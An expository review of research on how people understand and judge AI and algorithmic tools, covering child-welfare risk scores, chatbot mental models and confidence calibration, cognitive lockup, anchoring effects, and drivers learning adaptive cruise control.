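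More recent research suggests that this selective attention is not limited to one hotline. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, so it does not rely on what people remember or choose to tell an interviewer. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. The Allegheny staff had also generally ignored middling scores, because they could not tell what had produced them. When Wildeman's caseworkers disagreed with a score, they attributed the difference to the tool's emphasis on the past and on particular risk factors, and to its lack of context. They seldom changed their decisions to match the score.

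Whether such criticisms are accurate depends on the tool. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, describe a similar tool in a Colorado county that gets most of its predictive power from families' past contact with child protection and does not use the current allegation. The criticism that the tool ignores the allegation is therefore accurate in that county, but it has been inaccurate in Allegheny since 2018. An experienced worker who moved between the two could bring along a belief that had been correct for years but was wrong about the new tool.

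The Colorado county also told its workers much more. They knew the inputs and what the score predicted, but got no explanation of individual scores. Their training in effect showed them part of the error boundary, by giving examples of when not to follow the tool. A child with no history might get a low score, but a clear allegation of sexual abuse would still require an investigation. A child with a long history might get a high score even though the new allegation did not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

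Even these workers may have found the scores hard to interpret. A score of 1 meant a chance of removal below 0.5%, a score of 15 meant 14%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. A 15 therefore carried less than a third of the risk of a 20, though someone could easily read it as three-quarters. The workers knew that risk did not rise evenly with the score, and the screen displayed the probability in a corner, but in their meetings they seem to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20.

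Grimon and Mills ran a randomized trial there from November 2020 to March 2022. For 4,681 children, they randomized whether the team deciding on an investigation could see the score. Children whose teams could see it went on to have 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not simply investigate the children with high scores. Their notes suggest that a summary of a family's history helped them concentrate on what had changed and on information the tool lacked. That would make sense for people who knew that the score left out the allegation. But the trial cannot show how much their knowledge of the tool contributed, because it compared having a score with not having one, and the same workers handled both sets of families.

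Other workplace studies record disagreement with a tool without checking whether the tool or its user is right. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice With Decubitus Risk Prediction Alerts* surveyed 55 nurses about a tool that predicts pressure ulcers (bedsores). Sixteen thought its risk estimates were higher than their own, and sixteen thought they were lower. Five agreed with both statements, which is possible if the tool's estimates were higher than theirs for some patients and lower for others. The nurses had noticed something about the tool's behaviour, but their answers don't show whether they could have predicted which patients it would misjudge.

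### When the system changes

Tullio and colleagues stopped their system from learning further once the screens went up, so that they could compare every worker's description with the same system. This made the comparison fairer, but it also made the workers' task easier than it would be with a spam filter or a recommender that keeps adapting.

*Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025) reports on logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. They came to trust the system even though they could clearly point out its imperfections. But inconsistencies and frequent attempts to improve the system made it harder for them to understand and control. Long experience with a system may therefore be less useful than it seems if much of it was with earlier versions.

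These experts, the eight human resources workers and the thirteen people at the Allegheny hotline are too few, and their workplaces too particular, to show how accurate workers' mental models are in general. The Allegheny evidence does suggest why frequent changes to a tool are a problem. Staff there could test a belief about the tool in minutes by running a case again, but someone who has been right for years has little reason to do so unless they hear that the tool has changed.

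## How well do people understand language models?

The Allegheny tool produces one number for one purpose, so its users could study it by running the same family through it twice. A chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, and a small change in wording can change the answer. Its users can be wrong about how it produces an answer, what else it connects to (such as a search engine, a memory of past conversations or another company's booking service), and how likely an answer is to be right. A person can make one of these mistakes without making the others.

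### Next words or a database

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about AI, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analyses their answers. Most respondents (86%) knew that chatbots write text and answer questions, so they had a basic functional model. Far fewer had a sound structural model. When asked what a chatbot does with a question, 45% chose "looking up the exact answer in a database". Only 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the correct option and 44% the database.

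Some of those who chose the database answer may have been thinking of web search, which many chatbots now use. Even when it searches the web, a chatbot writes new text based on what it finds, and that text can be wrong. Someone who thinks chatbots look up their answers in a database has no reason to expect an invented quotation or court case. Only 51% of the adults knew that "hallucination" means a chatbot making things up, and users (49%) were no more likely to know this than non-users (52%).

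In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who probably knew more than most. The participants, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, were mainly designers and computer scientists with master's degrees, and rated their technical knowledge at 8.1 out of 10 on average. All had regularly used chatbots to search for information over the past year. Each person was interviewed for 15 minutes, thought aloud while doing four search tasks, such as identifying a mushroom or choosing an email service, and was then interviewed again.

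Most of the 16 participants could describe a chatbot correctly in general terms, as a statistical model that learns from a huge amount of internet text and writes a response to the user's question. But eleven were unclear about how the training data, the model and their own question combined to produce a response. One said that the system calculates the probability of the next word, but then said that it finds "corresponding resources in this database" and assembles a response from them. Degachi and colleagues conclude that most of these mental models were too abstract to explain individual searches, and vague enough for people to hold contradictory beliefs.

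By Kieras's standard, this knowledge was too general to help, since people can't use "it predicts the next word" to decide whether to eat the mushroom. The participants' functional knowledge was often more useful. Some thought chatbots do best on subjects where many online sources agree, and three knew that a leading question makes a chatbot more likely to agree with them. Some started a new chat when the old one got stuck.

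Degachi and colleagues also tested whether a more transparent interface would help. They built four versions of a search chatbot, using a GPT-4 model from early 2024 and Google search:

| Version | What it showed |
|---|---|
| 1 | The answer only |
| 2 | The answer and links to sources |
| 3 | The same, plus the search query that the system had written |
| 4 | The same, plus a yes-or-no line on whether the answer was in the sources |

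Participants liked the links and used them to check answers, but most did not infer from them that the system had searched the web. Some had previously seen chatbots invent links or add them after writing an answer. Three participants who already knew more about chatbots, including that they could search online, did infer that the system had searched. The researchers had added the search query to show that the system took account of the earlier conversation. Participants sensibly used it to repeat the search in an ordinary search engine, but they learned nothing from it about the conversation history. Degachi and colleagues conclude that transparency made the system easier to interpret only for people whose mental models were already fairly complete.

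Average satisfaction with the four versions, in order, was 5.00, 4.60, 3.38 and 4.33 on a seven-point scale. Degachi and colleagues suggest that transparency may make people more aware of a system's limitations. But everyone used the versions in the same order, so tiredness or growing impatience could also explain the drop. The differences may also be partly chance, because there were 16 participants and their ratings varied widely.

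### Where a hotel booking goes

A person can understand next-word prediction and still not know who receives their credit card number. *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 Americans aged 18 to 62 about where the data they give a chatbot goes. Each participant began booking a New York hotel through two chatbots, using invented personal details, and stopped just before submitting the booking. Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while OpenAI's ChatGPT used a plug-in from the travel company Expedia. Participants then drew a diagram of where they thought their data had gone.

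The drawings and interviews revealed four mental models, which differed in the role they gave the chatbot.

| Name of the model | Where the user's data goes | Gemini | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key player | To the chatbot, which passes it to its parent company and completes the booking | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | Through the chatbot to the parent company, which books through the hotel service | 4 | 0 |
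| Representation | To the parent company, because the chatbot and the company are the same thing | 4 | 0 |
| Agent | To the chatbot, which passes it to the hotel service | 9 | 21 |

The "agent" model leaves out the company that runs the chatbot. All 21 participants described ChatGPT this way, although OpenAI receives anything a user types into it. The "key player" model instead leaves out the hotel service.

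These beliefs were related to whom people trusted. Those who saw Gemini as simply Google trusted or distrusted both equally. One participant who held the key player model thought Google had stricter rules for personal data than Gemini, and hoped his details were in Google's database.

Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, compared with five about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues partly attribute this to the Expedia icon on ChatGPT's screen, since people knew the company and already associated it with hotels. Gemini displayed a Google Hotels icon too, but most participants didn't notice it. If this explanation is right, the Expedia icon reassured people about Expedia and gave them a simpler and more consistent mental model, but the model was still incomplete because they forgot about the company that wasn't shown.

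But some of the difference may have been reasonable. ChatGPT sent people to Expedia's site to finish booking, whereas Gemini appeared to complete the booking itself. Some participants also had long-standing worries about Google. Wang and colleagues judge all four models to be incomplete or inaccurate because several companies may hold data in such a system. They did not check each drawing against a record of where the data went.

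Both chatbots have changed since these interviews, most of which took place when Gemini was still called Bard. The number of possible connections has grown, especially for agents that act through tools. Memory adds another route for data. Few of Degachi's participants mentioned that companies may use conversations to train later models.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared how well people and language models can judge whether the models' answers are correct. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns a probability to each option. Researchers can see these probabilities and treat the one for the chosen option as the model's confidence, but users normally see only the text.

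Confidence can be good or bad in two ways. It is well calibrated if it matches the rate of success, so that of all the answers to which someone gives a 70% chance, about 70% are right. To measure calibration error, Steyvers and colleagues sorted judgments into bins by confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

calibration error = Σ (share of judgments in the bin) × |average confidence − share right|

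Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is measured by the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a chatbot gets 60 of 100 answers right. If Ana gives every answer a 60% chance of being right, she is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which 40 are wrong. If Ben gives every right answer a 95% chance and every wrong one 90%, he greatly overestimates the chatbot, but his discrimination is perfect because he always rates right answers above wrong ones. The calibration gap is the difference between how well calibrated the model's confidence is and how well calibrated people's confidence in the model is. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones.

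In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

| | GPT-3.5, multiple choice | PaLM 2, multiple choice | GPT-4o, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| Discrimination by the model's confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination by people | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

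People were only slightly better than chance at telling the models' correct answers from incorrect ones. They also generally overestimated the models' accuracy, the finding UC Irvine (2025) emphasized when it announced the journal version of the study. Some of this overestimation may have arisen because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were wrong more often than people may expect from chatbots. That would not explain why people had trouble telling correct answers from incorrect ones, since someone who expects too much of a chatbot can still judge which of its answers are more likely to be correct.

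Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at judging answers on it. Most people probably knew too little to check the content and could judge an answer only by how the model had written its explanation.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanation and the confidence it expressed. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But the long explanations didn't help them pick out the right answers, as their discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

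People also had less confidence in answers that began with "I am not sure" than in those that began with "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, both gaps narrowed. This suggests that people would judge answers more accurately if chatbots expressed doubt when their internal probabilities were low, although nobody in the experiment used a chatbot that did so consistently.

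Judging the chatbot more accurately did not help people answer better. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, and they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not improve their choices, because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the correct one. Such wording would be more useful to someone who could look the answer up.

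### If it can do calculus, can it do arithmetic?

People also judge a chatbot by what they have seen it do, because nobody can test it on every question. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) defines the human generalization function as the rule that turns what a person has seen a model get right or wrong into beliefs about how it will do elsewhere.

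Their example shows how this can make a more capable model worse to use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Users of the first model see its limits and give it only arithmetic, so every answer they get is right. Users of the second see it handle advanced calculus and trust it with all mathematics. If they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers will be wrong.

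We can safely infer that a human student who knows advanced calculus can also do simpler mathematics, because students usually learn the simpler material first. A language model need not acquire skills in that order. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux which found that people project human ideas of difficulty onto language models. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

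Vafa and colleagues studied such inferences by asking people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showing them how a model had answered another question, and asking again. They collected 18,972 examples covering 79 kinds of task, from law to tracking who is playing where in a football match. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimate, so the researchers increasingly used pairs that were likely to.

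People's generalizations were fairly predictable. BERT, an older and much smaller language model, learned to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, with a discrimination score of 0.81. Its predictions also suggest that wrong answers change beliefs more often than right ones (46% versus 32% of the time).

The inferences people drew about Llama-2, a model from 2023, were often wrong. After seeing it solve an economics problem, people became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but it got the sum wrong. It correctly tracked the positions of players in one football puzzle, then failed on another with almost the same wording.

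Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well people's expectations matched their performance. For each question the score is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the person's belief that it will be right, and α is the weight given to wrong answers. A user with α = 1 would use the model whenever its chance of being right seemed to be above 50%. With α = 99, they would need to be 99% sure. The researchers rescaled the totals to run from 0 to 1.

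| Confidence needed before using the model | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds but the worst at 99%, where Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, came first. Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

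At the 99% threshold, however, the best and worst models are only about one percentage point apart, and the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that the model gets wrong. This part of the study also used BERT's estimates of what people would think, based on a survey about unnamed models. The result is good evidence that capability alone does not remove false confidence, but only weak evidence that it makes false confidence worse.

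Newer experiments confirm that people carry beliefs from one task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use a simulated assistant whose accuracy was fixed at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel planning and 90% for questions about pictures. Participants did the tasks in varying orders. When someone rated the assistant's accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task, they rated it about 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh as the rational choice, but in everyday use some carryover seems sensible, as long as it isn't too much, because a system that does well at one task may well come from a developer whose systems are good at others.

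Many researchers call this unevenness a "jagged frontier", because AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested whether people avoid such a system. In their study, 577 Americans watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. It made one, three or five mistakes, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool to earn 50 cents.

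As expected, people bid less when the tool made more mistakes, with average bids of 27, 24 and 21 cents. But people who had seen it fail at easy diagrams bid only slightly less than those who had seen it fail at hard ones (23 cents against 25), a difference that was not statistically significant. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a strange error boundary if they can see clearly where it is. The diagrams ran from easy to hard or from hard to easy, which made the pattern easy to spot. Ordinary chatbot use is less orderly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users who get a correct answer to one prompt and a confident mistake on another that looks much the same.

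### What newer models change

Models have improved greatly since Steyvers and Vafa ran their experiments, and this can make people's beliefs more accurate without anyone learning anything. If someone gives every chatbot answer a 90% chance of being right, and the model is right 55% of the time, they overestimate its accuracy by 35 points. If a newer model is right 92% of the time on the same questions, their calibration error falls to 2 points, but they still can't tell which 8% of the answers are wrong.

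Better models have probably also made some generalizations safer. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave a leading model 87 open problems in research mathematics, and it solved about 10% of them. A user who infers that such a model can do basic sums is much less likely to be wrong than one who inferred the same about Llama-2.

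But the model had estimated its chance of success at 62% on average. Its estimates tended to be higher for the problems it went on to solve, with a discrimination score of 0.71. They would therefore have helped someone decide which problems to try first, but anyone who took them literally would have expected about six times as many solutions as the model found.

Models are often overconfident on more ordinary questions too. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that their confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gave more nuanced estimates, however. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

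Models' ability to discriminate between correct and incorrect answers is also limited. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that models' discrimination scores on realistic factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, as were those of the models in Steyvers's experiment. In one of its examples, a model would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to reduce its error rate from 25% to 5%. Even if chatbots always matched their wording to their confidence, they would therefore still sound sure of some wrong answers and unsure of many right ones.

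These four studies measured the models' confidence, not their users'. The 2026 experiments with users, by Biswas and by Anthis, controlled how often the AI made mistakes and did not ask people to judge a current chatbot's explanations. It is therefore unclear whether people can now tell correct answers from incorrect ones any better than in the study by Steyvers and colleagues, where their discrimination score was about 0.59.

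Some mistakes may have become harder to avoid. When errors are rare, users have less chance to learn where the system is likely to fail. Chatbots can also now search the web, which was still uncommon when Degachi and colleagues ran their study. The old belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database is now partly right, because a chatbot may search the web for some answers and write others from its training alone, even in the same conversation.

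## Does experience correct a wrong model?

In the 2025 survey, regular chatbot users were no better than other adults at saying how a chatbot produces its answers. The listeners whom Kulesza and colleagues had not taught about a music recommender scored no better after using it for five days. But the Allegheny staff learned to predict their tool's scores with almost no instruction. The results differ partly because the systems let people see different things.

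### What use can and cannot show

People learn well from use when the same action has the same visible result every time. That is how the rote group on the phaser panel largely caught up with the people who had studied the diagram. Users of machine-learning systems often have much less information to learn from. Some of the system's inputs never appear on the screen, however long they use it.

Failures may also be too rare to notice. Suppose a spam filter wrongly junks one in every 200 messages from new senders. Someone who receives 100 such messages has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of losing none of them, and will reasonably conclude that the filter is safe. If a message goes missing, the user won't know unless they look in the junk folder. Users discover missed spam much sooner because it lands in the inbox.

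People also don't learn about options they never try. If Ben thinks the filter penalizes large attachments and always asks people to send him small ones, every email that arrives will seem to support his theory.

### Simplified models and cognitive lockup

Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people operate complex machinery, had a theory of why experienced users can hold on to a mistaken model. As Tullio and colleagues summarize it, expert users form a simplified model of a system that accounts for most of what they have seen, rather than a complete one.

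Moray described the reduced model as a homomorphism, a mathematical term for a map that can merge several things into one while keeping the relations between them. Suppose Carla knows that her spam filter scores words, but merges the sender's past record and other people's junk markings into one idea, the sender's "reputation". Senders with bad records are usually the ones other people mark as junk, so her model predicts well and is easier to remember than the full list of factors.

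Moray's *A lattice theory approach to the structure of mental models* sets out the mathematics and gives several ways such a model can produce errors. The user may have connected causes and effects that are not connected in the system, as Ben did with attachments. The system may change until the old model no longer matches it. Or the user may need to separate a merged idea into the parts it stands for. For example, when a charity's letter lands in the junk folder, Carla can blame the charity's reputation, but she can't tell whether the cause is its own record or thousands of readers who are tired of its appeals.

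Carla could improve her model by splitting "reputation" into its parts. But a familiar model can become so ingrained that people fit each new surprise into it instead. Moray called this cognitive lockup. If the filter junks a letter from a blameless sender because of its wording, Carla may decide that the sender must have done something wrong. The office worker who believed in the remote control reasoned the same way, and none of the workers in that study changed their basic theory much over the six weeks. Lockup is hardest to break in people with long experience, because they are the most confident in their model.

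Some of this resistance is sensible. One odd result is weak evidence against a mental model that has worked a hundred times, especially when the system's output depends partly on chance. The resistance becomes a problem when users can explain away any result.

### A meter that moved at random

Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, tested how far people would go to make sense of a system whose output was meaningless. They asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. A gauge above the text box moved as they typed, and the instructions said it showed an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was.

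In fact, the gauge took small random steps. It responded only to words of more than four letters, so that it seemed to skip uninformative words such as "the" and "of". Over a session, it drifted slowly in one direction. Nearly twice as many people rated it accurate as inaccurate. The median rating was 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, or "slightly accurate".

Many participants tested the meter and were satisfied. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw the gauge rise both times, and concluded that it associated family and trust with good feelings. A gauge that moved up or down at random would rise for both words a quarter of the time, and more often if it was already drifting upwards. Typing "father" ten times would have been a much better test. Another participant added a few positive words to a gloomy paragraph and saw little change, but was also persuaded, calling this lack of sensitivity "somewhat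 impressive".

Other participants explained away readings that seemed wrong, although they were better placed than any program to judge their own moods. One said, "I did not give it enough to work with". Another called the meter somewhat inaccurate because one of the three events had been negative, then decided it was "rather accurate" because the other two had been very positive. Three participants wrote as though the meter could detect how they really felt, whatever they had written. One of them thought the writing alone should have scored close to neutral, but accepted a much more negative reading because the week had been hard.

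Springer and colleagues describe the study as a small pilot. The first four participants were the researchers' own contacts, and the researchers changed the meter after each of them. The other eight were volunteers from Reddit. Everyone used the meter only once, and a meter that drifts in one direction will match many people's moods by chance. The study also had no working meter for comparison, so the ratings may partly reflect politeness or low standards. The participants' reasons are more informative than their ratings. They show people fitting contrary evidence into a belief they had formed only minutes earlier, so cognitive lockup does not seem to require years of experience.

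*What Are You Hiding?* (2018) describes a second experiment, using a meter that worked at least some of the time. It estimated mood from the text with a statistical model, and some participants also saw each word highlighted to show how it had contributed to the score. According to Springer's summary in *User Perceptions of Intelligent Systems*, people who saw the highlighting thought the meter more accurate than other participants did when it was badly wrong, but less accurate when it was right. The highlighting may have helped people excuse wrong scores, while revealing odd details behind correct ones.

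### Strengths first or weaknesses first

Springer's participants already believed that the meter was intelligent because the instructions had told them so. People also form beliefs from the first few things they see a system do. Psychologists use the term "anchoring" for the lasting influence of early information. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) measured it in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, using a program that recognizes activities in cooking videos.

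Students acted as inspectors checking whether kitchen staff followed rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". They could ask a program to search 30 videos for an action, an object and a place, and it sorted the videos into matches and non-matches. Four of the rules depended on things the program recognized well, such as carrots, and four on things it recognized badly, such as pineapples. Everyone worked through the same rules in about 20 minutes, but some saw the program's strengths first and others its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations showing which parts of the video the program had used and what it had detected there.

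The analysis covered 110 students. Those who saw the system's weaknesses first made significantly fewer mistakes about the rules. The effect was moderate, at roughly half a standard deviation, and order accounted for about 6% of the variation in mistakes (F(1, 106) = 6.55, partial η² = 0.058). Nourani and colleagues attribute the difference to overreliance among the students whose first impression was good.

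But the students who began with the weaknesses later underestimated how well the program recognized the things it was good at, compared with those who began with the strengths (F = 6.24, partial η² = 0.056). They were also less confident in these estimates, although that difference was barely significant (F = 3.94). By this point both groups had worked through the same eight rules, so anyone who had kept a fair tally would have given the same estimates in either order.

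The two groups did not differ significantly in their estimates of the program's weaknesses. Nourani and colleagues suspect this was because some weaknesses were harder to spot than others. If the program wrongly reported a pineapple, the video appeared in a short list of matches, where a student would probably watch it, but if it missed one, the video stayed in a much longer list of non-matches that few people would search.

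In a prediction test at the end, students saw 12 still images and said whether the program would count each as a match for a given search. They were right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and neither the order nor the explanations significantly affected their accuracy. The explanations made students more confident in their predictions but did not remove the effect of order on mistakes.

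Students who saw the program's strengths first gave better estimates of what it did well, but they predicted its output no better and made more mistakes with it. Nourani and colleagues' claim that seeing strengths first produces a better mental model is therefore too simple. The experiment can't show how long a first impression lasts beyond 20 minutes. Nourani and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kim, Yang and Zhang in which early errors reduced people's reliance on an algorithm, while later errors reduced it only temporarily.

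### What players learned about WordBot

Experience gave participants better evidence in the study *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* (Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2020). They played a word-guessing game in which an AI partner, WordBot, gave one-word hints about a secret word. At the end of each round, they learned the word and could see whether the hints had made sense.

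To judge the players' beliefs, Gero and colleagues first needed an accurate account of WordBot. Knowing its design was not enough. WordBot had access to a database that listed Paris as the capital of France and the home of the Louvre, but its hints for "Paris" were "city", "usa" and "plant". The researchers therefore analysed how it played, and divided what a model of such a system should cover into three parts. Global behaviour is how the system acts over a whole game or several games, such as whether it remembers earlier rounds. Knowledge distribution is which subjects it knows well or badly, which is close to what other researchers call the error boundary. Local behaviour is how it produces a single output, such as whether a hint is a synonym or an opposite.

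Eleven people recruited at IBM thought aloud as they played. Their most common remarks, 18 out of 100, were about unexpected moves. Some players defended WordBot even when its hints were clearly useless, much as people had defended the mood meter. Others blamed it at once and were slow to admit that they had misunderstood a reasonable hint, but they often changed their minds when they learned the secret word. For example, one player had assumed that hints would always be synonyms and discovered that they could be opposites.

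Another 89 people played online and then rated how much they agreed with statements about WordBot. The researchers compared the better half of the players ("winners") with the rest ("losers").

| Part of the model | Statement about WordBot | What WordBot did | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global behaviour | Adjusts its hints to my guesses | Rarely | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Global behaviour | Remembers past games | Never | 3.6 | 4.4 |
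| Knowledge distribution | Knows about pop culture | Had no training data on it | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Knowledge distribution | Knows about places | 35% of hints were bad | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Knowledge distribution | Knows about food | 11% of hints were bad | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| Local behaviour | Gives many synonyms | 29% of the time | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Local behaviour | Gives many opposites | 11% of the time | 3.5 | 4.6 |

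The differences were statistically significant for adjusting hints, remembering games and giving opposites. Gero and colleagues conclude that people who won more had more accurate models. Those models may have helped them win, or they may have got clearer evidence from winning. The losers also agreed more with every statement in the table, so some of the gap could come from a general tendency to agree, or to credit WordBot with abilities.

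More practice alone did not help. The answers of people who had played ten rounds did not differ significantly from those of people who had played five. However, five extra rounds are not many, and they may have included few surprises. The study better supports the idea that people revise a model when something contradicts it than the idea that they revise it with time.

### Learning by retraining

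Players could not change WordBot and had to wait for it to do something revealing, but the people studied in *Human Model Evaluation in Interactive Supervised Learning* (Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman, 2011) could change their system whenever they liked. They used the Wekinator, software that learns to turn physical gestures into sounds or labels. A user makes a gesture, chooses the sound or label it should produce, repeats this for other gestures, and then trains the system, which usually takes a few seconds or less. The user can then try out gestures and hear or see what the system has learned.

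Seven composers used the Wekinator over ten weeks, 21 students used it for a course assignment, and a professional cellist used it to recognize bow strokes from sensors in her bow. None of them had much background in machine learning, and the software included no tutorial on it. The students retrained their systems about four times per task on average, and most often changed the training examples in between.

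Ten of the students said they had learned to give clearer examples. One found that tilting a motion sensor all the way worked better than tilting it halfway. Some worked out that they should record about the same number of examples of each kind, a standard principle that nobody had taught in class. The cellist developed different strategies for different problems. If a stroke was easy to recognize, she varied everything else, such as speed and string, to make the system robust. If it was hard, she kept everything else constant so that the system would pick up only the difference that mattered.

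Users also learned what the system could not do. Twelve students chose different gestures after their original ones failed or an unplanned one turned out to be useful. When the system kept confusing two of the cellist's bow strokes, she examined her playing and found that her technique did not distinguish them clearly. Improving her technique improved both the recognizer and her sound.

Trying the system revealed faults that a standard accuracy score missed. The Wekinator could also run cross-validation, the test on held-back training data that the office study had used. For six of the cellist's tasks, Fiebrink and colleagues compared these scores with her own ratings of successive versions. In four of the six, versions with higher scores tended to get lower ratings, with correlations from -0.44 to -0.74. In one early version, all the examples of one bow position had the wrong label. The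 system learned the wrong labels easily, so it scored well despite being useless. The cellist noticed the problem when she played, fixed the examples and eventually gave the systems for all four tasks 10 out of 10.

These correlations come from one musician and, in some tasks, very few versions. The evidence that the students learned is mostly their own account in a graded assignment, without a comparison group or a prediction test. But the cellist's repairs are good evidence that she had learned something about how her examples affected the result. She had advantages that most users lack, because she knew which stroke she had just played and could correct the examples and try again within seconds.

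### Warnings that drivers never needed

Adaptive cruise control provides a clearer test of how experience changes people's initial beliefs. It keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it to maintain a distance from the vehicle ahead. Its sensors can't handle every situation, so the driver sometimes has to take over. It is not a learning system and does not change with use, so it should be easier to understand than a spam filter.

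In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave each of 51 drivers one of three descriptions of the same adaptive cruise control system. One was correct, one left out problems that drivers would meet, and one added problems that would never occur. Everyone then drove the same 56-kilometre stretch of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, summarizes the results.

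With experience, all three groups moved towards the beliefs of the correctly informed drivers. Drivers who had been told nothing about the problems learned about them on the road, but their trust in the system fell steadily and did not recover. Trust grew among the correctly informed drivers, although they met the same problems. It also grew, from a lower starting point, among the drivers who had been given false warnings.

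The drivers also had a secondary visual task, which they could neglect when they expected trouble. Correctly informed drivers did less of it as a difficult situation developed, whereas those given the idealized description began to do so only after the system had surprised them once. Drivers who had been warned of problems that didn't exist were already less alert to them by the second drive, as their false beliefs faded.

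In this group, fading made the model more accurate, because the warnings were false. But a driver who has never met a problem can't tell whether the warning about it was false or the problem is just rare. Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, found the same fading on real roads. Fifteen drivers read the owner's manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their learning followed a power law, in which each doubling of practice brings a similar proportional gain, and levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours. Limitations that never came up on the route tended to fade from their mental models. Beggiato and colleagues recommend reminding drivers of these limitations periodically.

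Car owners drive on more varied roads. *How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2022) followed 39 people who had just bought their first car with adaptive cruise control. Their understanding improved over six months, mainly because they learned more about the system's limitations. But drivers who knew little about the system did not improve, and some did worse on the last test than on the first. Some of these drivers were highly confident in their knowledge, so they had little reason to look for mistakes.

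### When practice helps

These studies suggest that practice improves a user's mental model when it regularly includes cases where a right model and a wrong one predict different outcomes. Hours of smooth motorway driving don't show a driver whether cruise control copes with everything or fails in certain situations. Goldin, in *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*, reports an AAA Foundation study in which drivers who met both routine and rare, difficult situations understood the system better than drivers who met only routine ones. For rare or dangerous failures, a simulator or a set of prepared examples can therefore teach in an afternoon what years of ordinary use might not. Nourani and colleagues suggest that such training should start with a system's strengths but include some errors early on, although they did not test this combination.

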